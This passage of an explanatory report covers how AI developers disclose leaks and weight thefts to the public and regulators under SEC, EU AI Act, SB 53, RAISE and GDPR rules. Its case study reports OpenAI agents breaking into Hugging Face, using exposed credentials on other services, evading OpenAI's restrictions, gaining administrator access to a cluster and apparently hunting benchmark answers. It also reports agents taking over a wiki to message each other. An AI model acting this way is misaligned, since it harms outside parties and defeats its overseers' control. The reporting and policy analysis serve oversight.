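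OpenAI could have covered the essentials in three sentences: a hacker copied technical discussions from an internal forum, investigators found no evidence of access to the models, and the company believed, for reasons it would give, that the hacker had acted alone. The statement would have caused some embarrassment. But OpenAI had already told its whole staff, so it could hardly expect the breach to stay secret, and when the news did come out, the coverage included the company's decision not to disclose it.

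### The SEC's cases against four companies

Listed companies in the United States have less freedom to stay silent or vague, because they must not mislead investors. On 22 October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, charged four current or former listed companies over how they had described past intrusions. All four had used Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds that Russian state hackers had tampered with to get into customers' systems. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024), a blogger's repost of the SEC's announcement, lists the penalties. The companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

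| Company | What it knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Two intrusions linked to SolarWinds, in which attackers copied out gigabytes of data | Described the risk of such events as hypothetical | $4 million |
| Avaya | Attackers had read emails and at least 145 files in its cloud file-sharing system | Attackers had accessed a "limited number" of email messages | $1 million |
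| Check Point | Attackers had got into its network | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Attackers had taken source code and reached a large store of encrypted customer credentials | Disclosed the attack, but not the nature of the code or the quantity of credentials | $990,000 |

The SEC also charged Unisys with having inadequate procedures for deciding what to disclose, which helps to explain its larger penalty.

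Avaya's case is the most useful for someone drafting a statement. What it wrote about the emails may have been true, but the SEC objected that it had left out the files, because a reader who learns that attackers saw a few emails will assume that they saw nothing else. Mimecast also misled readers without inventing anything. Like Avaya, it used the phrase "limited number", but for source code repositories, when attackers had taken at least half of the code for three parts of its service.

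The SEC reasoned that a company that has suffered an attack should not "further victimize" its shareholders by playing the attack down, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the majority of judging the companies with hindsight and of basing its charges on undisclosed details that were not material, meaning that a reasonable investor would not have considered them important. They also predicted that companies would pad their filings with trivia to protect themselves.

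Few shareholders would probably have sold Avaya stock over 145 leaked files, but a customer whose contract was in one of those files would have wanted to know. A statement that uses securities law as a guide to wording can therefore satisfy investors but omit what the people harmed by the leak need to know.

SEC policy has since moved towards the view of the dissenters, who were both in the Commission's majority by November 2025. That month the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds itself and the company's head of security, and gave up the right to bring it again. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case", so other companies can't rely on it for leniency.

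The disclosure rules are also under review. Parker Poe's *SEC Announces Regulation S-K Review* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on what listed companies must tell investors, including about cybersecurity risks. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) says he aims to make materiality the only standard for disclosure, and expects final rules from the wider programme in early 2027. According to Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda*, the enforcement staff have also shifted their focus from large corporate fines, which mostly fall on blameless shareholders, to individual executives who commit fraud.

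Another set of penalties like those of 2024 therefore looks unlikely for now. But Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported that lawyers were still preparing for scrutiny of cyber disclosures at the start of the year. The four companies published the offending descriptions in 2021 and 2022 and paid penalties for them in late 2024, so a company that words a statement loosely today may have to defend it to a different Commission. A&O Shearman doubts that all the current reforms will outlast the present administration.

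Most AI developers that suffer a leak will not be listed companies, so these rules won't apply to them directly. The cases are still a good guide to which sentences look bad when someone later compares them with the company's internal records.

### Objections to naming what is unknown

Companies have reasons to leave unknowns out of a first statement, and some of those reasons are better than others.

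A public statement that lists everything the company hasn't checked could frighten people who turn out to have lost nothing. People who receive many such notices may also stop reading them.

A vague statement can cause alarm too, because outsiders fill the gaps with guesses. After the Mythos report, David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got access, then "it's already been breached by China". He inferred this from how easy the access seemed, and cited no evidence that anyone in China had the model. A fuller statement from Anthropic might not have changed his mind, but reporters could have printed its findings next to his guess.

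Long lists of hypothetical harms can cause needless alarm. A public statement should start with the unknowns that readers can do something about, such as a password that intruders may have read, and leave the rest for a longer document. Some alarm is appropriate, though, when a company can't tell whether criminals have read its customers' chats.

Banking groups argue that public disclosure can help attackers. In April 2026, five associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow its rule that listed companies must publicly disclose material incidents, along with a related rule on risk management, according to the legal blog freewritings.law. One of them, the Independent Community Bankers of America, argues that published operational details can serve as a "roadmap for threat actors" (ICBA (2026) summarizes the letter). SIFMA's earlier *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management*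 says that disclosure can also interfere with police investigations and that ransomware criminals have used the rule for extortion.

Publishing a list of unread logs would show the intruders how much the company has noticed. If they still have access, they could delete those logs or switch to a route that nobody is watching. The company should therefore close the access and copy the affected machines before it publishes, so that the intruders can no longer destroy the evidence. It can then describe the unread logs in general terms, such as "network records for late May", without naming a server. It can give regulators the full list in confidence, as it can with details of a model's dangerous abilities.

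A company that publishes what it knows about a leak, including what it doesn't yet know, gives criminals less to threaten it with, so the risk of extortion is a weaker reason to stay quiet than it seems. In November 2023 a ransomware gang reported one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. That tactic works only against a company that has kept quiet.

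Admitting what has not been assessed invites lawsuits, because a claimant's lawyer may quote "we have not reviewed these records" as an admission of negligence. Publishing an estimate is riskier. If a company judges copying "unlikely (20–45%)" and the weights then appear online, the company will appear to have been wrong, even though events with those odds happen fairly often. The five associations want explicit legal protection for forward-looking statements about cyber incidents. This seems reasonable if the protection covers honest estimates but not careless ones.

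Silence protects a company poorly, though. Mercor confirmed very little about its breach in 2026 and still faced at least seven class actions. The SEC's four cases concerned facts that the companies knew but omitted or described vaguely, and no company was penalized for saying that its investigation was unfinished.

In July 2024, well before the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds, a federal judge dismissed most of it, including the claims about the company's first announcements after the attack. He found that those claims relied on hindsight and speculation, and he considered how early the company was in its investigation when it made the announcements. This was one court's view of one company's filings, and it doesn't protect a company that hides what it already knows. But it suggests that a company is safer if it dates its first statement, describes how far the investigation has got,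 and keeps a record of the evidence it had for each sentence on that day.

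## Reporting to regulators in stages

A company largely decides what goes into its public statements, but regulators set the deadlines and contents of the reports they receive. Up to five sets of rules can apply when model weights leak from a developer with customers in Europe and the United States. Two, on personal data and on listed companies, cover every industry. The other three are very new and specific to advanced AI models. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

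Some rules require a report whenever model weights are stolen, while others require one only after someone has died or been injured.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (reprinted in SpringLex, 2024) requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. The article doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary Code of Practice does set deadlines, and companies can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, and although it must still report under Article 55, it has to work out for itself how much delay is "undue".

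The Code's deadlines depend on what the incident led to. They run from the day the company first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

| Consequence | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
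| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer therefore has half as long to report stolen weights as to report a death. The shorter deadline makes some sense because authorities may still be able to prevent some of the harm from a recent theft.

The Code's glossary defines "exfiltration" to include "access" to the weights by an unauthorised actor, even if the actor does not copy them. The fictional developer in the earlier tables knew that intruders had opened its weights but judged copying unlikely. It would still have to report to the AI Office within five days of reading its storage log.

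A company could argue on two grounds that it need not report a theft of model weights. The first is that the deadlines apply when the "involvement" of a model led to a breach, which is an awkward description of a theft of the model itself. The glossary mostly settles this, since its definition covers theft by outsiders as well as by the model. The second argument is stronger. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm, and it prevails where the Code's definition conflicts with it, so a theft that harmed no one would not be a serious incident. But the Code explicitly names weight exfiltration and is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, so a signatory that relied on this second argument to avoid reporting would be taking a considerable risk.

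The third and more worrying way out is that the duties in Article 55 apply only once a company places a model on the market, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. A thief would often prefer a model that the company hasn't released yet. The Code covers risks during development, so a signatory might still feel bound to report, but the legal duty behind the Code is weaker before release.

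### What goes into each EU report

The initial report has seven items: the incident's start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any actions the company recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, can come later.

Companies report all this "to the best of their knowledge", with approximate dates if they don't have exact ones. If they don't yet have a required piece of information, they must record that in the report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, interprets the duty in the same way. The Commission's November 2025 template has fields for the same list. The law firm adds that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template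 has none. Developers should therefore write the status at the top of the report, because an official reading it later may otherwise mistake a first guess for a conclusion.

If a developer marks a fact as "not yet known", an official can't tell whether an effect is unassessed or undetermined, so the developer should say which in the text. Under "resulting harm", it might write, "We know of no victim. We have not yet assessed what the model could do without its safety measures, and will do so by 30 June. We searched the main model-sharing sites and could not determine whether anyone is running a copy." The official then knows which answer to expect in the next report.

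While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The Code counts an incident as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. Nobody can retrieve stolen weights, so without "if possible" the company might have to send updates on a weight theft forever. But this wording also lets the reports stop while a thief is still using the model. The company should therefore state in the final report that the copy is still missing, and keep the "undetermined" entries. It must keep its documentation for at least five years.

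### How the EU rules work in practice

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same article reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The separate incident form for high-risk systems is therefore less urgent. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with fines and other powers for cases where talks are not enough.

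OpenAI filed what TNW calls the first serious incident report of this new period. The report concerned AI agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, and it did not involve theft. A Commission spokesman said that a company must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures you are aiming to take", but would not say when the report had arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. TNW also notes that an incident with no demonstrated harm has no obvious deadline. Weight theft is an exception because the Code lists it by name.

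The Commission's AI Office followed up with its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to the news outlet Rapporteur, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If officials have to ask for the number of incidents, the reports they already hold probably don't give them a complete list.

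### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury".
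2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can happen without anyone being hurt. Oddly, this means a developer might have to report immediately if a model tricked it and copied out its own weights, but would not have to report a human thief taking the same file until somebody was hurt.

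The normal deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the critical safety incident. A theft of weights becomes such an incident only when it leads to an injury, and the 15 days start when the developer learns of this, which may be months or years after the theft.

Developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A weight theft doesn't meet that definition until someone has died or been injured. Read literally, then, the 24-hour rule doesn't cover a theft that is about to cause its first death or injury. A sensible developer would call the police anyway, and a court might well read the law more broadly.

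The reporting form requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of the model. A developer can say in the statement what it doesn't yet know, but the law doesn't require it to. If the developer learns more later, it "may" file an amended report, but this provision doesn't require it to correct the first one. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

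Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, which should make developers less afraid to be candid. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, according to the codified text published by Counsel Stack. A summary that lists no weight thefts will be poor evidence that none happened, because developers don't have to report most of them.

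California said that the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI did disclose the incident to the EU's AI Office, and Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

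California had considered a wider trigger in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill covered the theft or accidental release of model weights if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho's outlet that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). As of November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a group report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed getting the government enough information on serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

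SB 53 keeps the wider idea only in its whistleblower chapter. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, which is part of that chapter, also counts weight thefts that lead to property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill originally had a trigger like the one Newsom vetoed. The version that the New York State Senate printed before the amendments defined a "safety incident" to include the theft or accidental release of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone had been injured.

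Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers don't yet have to report under it. The amendments brought most of the act into line with California's, including its definition that a weight theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Comparisons from 2025, such as Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), describe the earlier bill and can mislead developers about their duties.

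The main difference from California is speed. A developer has 72 hours to report after it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. It therefore can't wait for proof, which is an improvement on California's "discovering". But the incident it believes has occurred must already include an injury. The required contents are about as brief as California's, so here too a report will include what the developer doesn't know only if the developer volunteers it.

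### The GDPR and Form 8-K

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies when a breach involves personal data. Under Article 33, the organisation must notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. As with the presumption in US health-privacy law, the organisation has to justify staying silent. The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the organisation's response, give a contact, and state the approximate number of people and records affected "where possible".

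Under Article 33(4), an organisation that can't provide all the information at once may provide it "in phases", as long as it causes no undue further delay. The article doesn't require the organisation to list what is missing, but European data-protection authorities recommend that it tell them in the first notice that more will follow. An estimate such as "between 500 and 2,000 people, pending a check for duplicates" is therefore more useful than a late exact figure.

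A leak of chat logs or other personal training data clearly falls under the GDPR, but it is less clear whether a theft of model weights does. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, took the view that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. If someone could extract people's data from the stolen model, its theft may be a personal data breach, even if nothing else was taken.

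In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to breaches likely to cause a high risk. This proposal is separate from the amendments that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. A developer should plan for 72 hours and use the extra time only after checking that the change has taken effect.

Listed companies in the United States have to disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. They must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The filing describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public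 safety.

Item 1.05 has the clearest rule on missing facts. If the company has not determined something the form requires, or the information is unavailable, it must say so in the form and then file an amendment within four business days of having the answer. Stating that something is undetermined is the opposite of what the SEC penalised in its 2024 cases. However, the form is public and concerns investors. A listed developer should check the current text before filing, because the SEC is reviewing its disclosure rules and banking groups have asked it to rescind this one.

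### One theft under five regimes

Suppose a developer discovers a weight theft in March 2027, after New York's law has taken effect. The developer is listed on a US stock exchange, has signed the EU Code, and is large enough to fall under both state laws. The model is already on sale in Europe. Nobody knows who has the stolen copy, and there is no known victim.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer learns or decides | What it has to file |
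|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March | Traffic records show that someone copied out the weights | Nothing yet; the Code's five days start |
| Monday 8 March, 10:00 | The copied folder also held the names and email addresses of 600 European testers | Initial report to the AI Office; the GDPR's 72 hours start |
| Thursday 11 March, 10:00 | It still doesn't know what else was in the folder | First notice to the data-protection authority, with the rest to follow |
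| Friday 12 March | Management decides that the theft is material | Nothing yet; the SEC's four business days start |
| Thursday 18 March | It can't yet estimate the cost | Form 8-K, stating that the financial impact is undetermined |
| Monday 5 April | The review of the folder is complete | First intermediate report to the AI Office; the remaining details should already have gone to the data-protection authority |
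| Tuesday 20 April | It finishes estimating the cost | Nothing yet; four more business days start |
| Monday 26 April | No change | Amended Form 8-K |
| Monday 3 May | No change | Second intermediate report to the AI Office |
| Friday 14 May | It completes its corrective measures | Nothing yet; the Code's 60 days start |
| Tuesday 13 July | The copy is still missing | Final report to the AI Office |

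The table omits California and New York because the developer doesn't have to report the theft to either state. It has reported the theft to two European authorities and disclosed it publicly in SEC filings, but if it is based in California, its home state may have to learn of the theft from the news.

Now suppose that on Tuesday 7 September the police tell the developer that somebody used the stolen model in an attack that seriously injured a person. New York's report is due by Friday 10 September and California's by 22 September, or within 24 hours if the model poses an imminent danger to others. The developer should also report the injury to the AI Office by 22 September. The thief will have had the weights for more than six months before either state has a right to a report.

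Most of the other filings would not be required if the facts were slightly different. A private company would not have to file a Form 8-K. If the folder contained only weights, and nobody could extract personal data from them, the GDPR wouldn't apply either, and the company would report only to the AI Office. If the stolen model was also unreleased, the developer could argue that Article 55 didn't cover it. The company could then have no clear legal duty under any of the five regimes to tell a regulator that its most capable model had been stolen.

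Leaks of evaluation material are even less likely to be reported. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers "associated assets" of a model, which might include test answers, but the two state laws mention only weights. A testing institute that loses the answers to a safety test isn't a model provider, and it may have no one to report to except the developers and regulators who rely on its scores.

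When a theft does have to be reported to several authorities, the developer should keep one dated master record with the four labels and draw every filing from it. The forms have different fields and deadlines, so separate teams working from separate notes will soon contradict each other. In the invented case, the AI Office could compare the public Form 8-K on 18 March with what the developer had told it in confidence ten days earlier. If the two accounts differ, the developer needs to be able to show which fact changed and when.

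### Harm or loss as the trigger

There are decent arguments for waiting for harm before requiring a report. A death or an injury is a clear event, while two companies could judge "increased risk" differently after identical thefts. A wide trigger can also produce more reports than officials can handle. If any unauthorised access to weights counts, an employee who opens the wrong folder out of curiosity could start a five-day deadline. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Reviewing minor incidents would leave them less time for cases of espionage. Each report also puts a description of a company's weaknesses on a government server, where someone else may steal it.

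A flood of reports seems unlikely for weight leaks, though. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. Even if each company reported several incidents a year, one official could read every report. A regulator can also accept a shorter form for trivial cases, which the Code allows because it ties the level of detail to the severity of the incident.

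A report made after the harm is also less useful. An agency that learns of a theft in March can warn likely targets, ask other developers whether they have seen the same intruders, and test what the stolen model can do. If it learns of the theft only in September, after the harm, it can mostly just investigate. SB 53 begins with a finding that timely reporting should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a trigger that requires a casualty serves that purpose badly. Harm triggers also depend on somebody tracing an injury back to a particular copy of a model, which a competent thief will try to prevent.

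Loss is therefore the better trigger for weights, with "access" limited to people outside the company or acting against its interests. A threshold based on likely risk, like the GDPR's, is better for training data and source code, because developers lose small amounts of them much more often and most of those losses hurt nobody. The trigger in SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill was a compromise for weights, but it left the developer to judge whether a theft had "demonstrably" raised the risk. A developer that hadn't tested its model without safeguards could demonstrate very little, which would have given it an excuse not to report.

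No reporting trigger works if the company doesn't notice the theft. Outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki after the agents had been active there for two months and made about 18,000 posts. A November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. That doesn't prove that they had none, and OpenAI has since promised one.

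### What company filings reveal about AI risks

Securities filings might fill part of any gap left by AI laws, since investors also want to know about AI risks. The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to earlier research cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares these warnings with the harm that AI systems later cause.

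The study covered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, the study included company filings from before and after the incident, which showed whether the company had ever disclosed that type of risk.

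| Company's disclosure of the risk type | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 50.0% |

The test was generous, since a company passed if it had mentioned the right kind of risk in general terms. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Even when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match, 26% of incidents remained undisclosed. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

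Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks that companies face and mostly leave out harm to other people. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors and attacks on AI systems, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information.

A weight theft would probably fall into the better-covered group, because it costs the company money and comes from an attack. This is only mildly encouraging, because the study mainly examined general warnings in annual reports, not the incident disclosures that Item 1.05 requires. A company can warn that its models might be stolen without disclosing that a theft has happened. The study also drew its incidents from public databases, so it omits thefts that companies kept quiet.

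Earlier cybersecurity research reviewed in the study suggests how such warnings lose their value. Companies that disclosed cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include the warning whether or not they were especially exposed. The same may now be happening with AI. Nearly three-quarters of large companies print an AI warning, so readers learn very little about any one company from seeing it in that company's report.

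## Updating and correcting the account

A developer that reports in stages will eventually contradict something it has already published. Regulators receive dated filings and can compare them. Customers and journalists usually have only a web page, which the developer can edit without telling them.

Some changes are updates, which add what investigators learned after publication, such as the result of a newly finished search. Others are corrections, which fix a statement that was wrong, or firmer than the evidence allowed, when it was published. The company should say which it is making, because after a correction readers will reasonably wonder what else the company got wrong for the same reason.

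### How to record a change

A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Give each change a date, a time and a time zone, and list it at the top of the page.
2. Leave the old wording visible next to the new wording, and mark it as replaced.
3. Say what evidence changed. If none did and the sentence was simply badly written, say that.
4. Follow the change through every other estimate, notice and filing that relied on the old statement.
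5. Tell the people affected before the public, or at the same moment.

Suppose the invented developer in the earlier tables finishes reading its traffic records for late May on 19 June, as planned, and finds no large transfer. Its entry might read:

> **Update, 19 June, 15:00 UTC.** We now think there is almost no chance (1–5%, high confidence) that the intruders copied the model weights. We previously judged this unlikely (20–45%, low confidence). We changed our estimate because we have now read the traffic records for 20–31 May and found no large transfer. Until today we had read only those for 1–5 June. This also lowers our upper limit on the chance that somebody is running a copy, from 24% to 4%. We sent this update to the AI Office and our 40 business customers at 14:00.

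The new figure comes from the same formula as before, now with full coverage. A knock-on change like the one to the upper limit is easy to miss when the two estimates are in different documents. Companies need to report reassuring and alarming changes in the same way. If a company explains the reassuring ones but makes the alarming ones without announcing them, readers will eventually notice.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

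In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems and took material related to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. The two companies then had to describe the same event from different sets of logs. Between them, they made at least nine dated statements or revisions in six weeks.

Hugging Face published first, on 16 July, three days after it shut the intruders out. It reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It did not yet know whose model was responsible, and it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. It promised to contact anyone affected and advised users to replace their access tokens.

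On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. It described its findings as preliminary but stated some of them much more firmly. It wrote that the models had obtained test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database", and that "all evidence" suggested a single-minded search for a solution to the benchmark.

Hugging Face answered the question about customers in its technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which reported that the intruders had reached five customer datasets. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), a useful log of how the public account changed, they had also reached records of searches, an internal database, credentials and some source code.

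OpenAI added seven points to the top of its page on 28 July. It reported that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and into a few more accounts during other evaluations. The models used one of the four to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. On 29 July, OpenAI added that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of events, and that two research organisations would assess the models' behaviour.

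Hugging Face revised its timeline in the same week. Reuters had reported that the intruders also compromised a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Modal told Reuters that the weakness was in the customer's own code and that nobody had compromised its platform, according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). On 29 July, Hugging Face changed its page to match Modal's account. A day later it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's deployment and softened its description of the five datasets. Dubach also records a corrected duration of about four and a half days for the whole campaign, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

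OpenAI gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and on 26 August it published a technical report with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The account now starts in May, when agents in training runs first got around OpenAI's restrictions. It also includes a later event, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

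| Subject | Earlier statement | Later statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' data | Still under assessment (16 July) | Intruders reached five customer datasets (27 July) | Confirmed |
| Public models and software | No evidence of tampering (16 July) | No unauthorised change shipped, but intruders had gained write access to some code (27 July) | Confirmed, with a caveat |
| Contents of the five datasets | Benchmark solutions (27 July) | Names and files suggest a connection to the benchmark (30 July) | Narrowed |
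| Where the test material was | Hugging Face's "production database" (21 July) | A separate internal database; intruders did not reach the main one (27 July) | Narrowed |
| The unnamed OpenAI model | "Pre-release" (21 July) | Never intended for release (28 July) | Withdrawn |
| Other services | None mentioned (21 July) | Four accounts on four services (28 July) | Widened |
| Private evaluation data | Unauthorised access to internal datasets (16 July) | Agents copied some private data into a public dataset (26 August) | Widened |
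| OpenAI's own systems | Models moved through its research environment (21 July) | Agents gained administrator access to a research cluster (August) | Widened |
| Start of the activity | First recovered action on 9 July (27 July) | Related activity from May (August) | Widened |
| The models' motive | Finding test solutions (21 July) | Mainly learning how the scoring worked (independent review, 26 August) | Disputed |

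Hugging Face handled the question about customers well. On 16 July it said that the assessment was unfinished, and 11 days later it gave the answer without having to retract anything. The statements that needed narrowing were those in which a company had presented an inference as fact.

### Where the old wording survived

The "production database" sentence is a small example of how an error persists. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* compares the two accounts and explains that the intruders got into a separate database that held the five datasets, but network restrictions kept them out of the main one behind Hugging Face's site. Most readers would take OpenAI's phrase "Hugging Face's production database" to mean the main one, though the sentence isn't exactly false, since the separate database also belonged to a production system. When OpenAI added a link to its August findings at the top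 of the page, it left the sentence further down and didn't mark it as superseded.

OpenAI put dated updates above the original text and left that text unchanged, so anyone can see what the company believed on 21 July. But a reader who skips to the main text gets the oldest version of each fact. A bracketed note beside each outdated sentence would have fixed that.

Hugging Face rewrote the text directly and kept the earlier versions on GitHub, which records every change to a file, so Dubach could link to the exact revisions. This record is excellent for readers who know where to look, but most customers don't check a blog post's edit history. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote that Hugging Face had "quietly" made the change about Modal. The 16 July notice has no update note, so a customer who finds it through a search engine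 months after the assessment finished will read that Hugging Face is "still completing" it.

The timeline's publication date is uncertain. The page gives 27 July, Reuters wrote that it came out on Tuesday, which was the 28th, and a later Fortune article gives the 29th. Time zones may explain part of the difference. The exact date would matter to anyone trying to work out which company disclosed a fact first.

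Other people's articles can also retain the old wording. Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* repeated the timeline's first version, in which the five datasets held challenge solutions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), published in August, quotes the weaker, corrected version. If the datasets held real solutions, anyone who relies on ExploitGym scores has to consider contamination, but a file with a suggestive name may contain nothing useful. Hugging Face could have sent the correction to the benchmark's maintainers and to the outlets that had covered the first version.

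### Statements that were true but incomplete

On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence directly followed a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so readers would naturally conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack itself.

The dates that OpenAI published in August are less flattering to the company. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the incident on the 16th. On the 17th, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on the 19th. On the 20th, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says this is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.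 OpenAI did discover anomalous activity internally, but six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Adding "on 19 July" to the original sentence would have prevented the misunderstanding.

(OpenAI did get the order of notification right. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on the 21st.)

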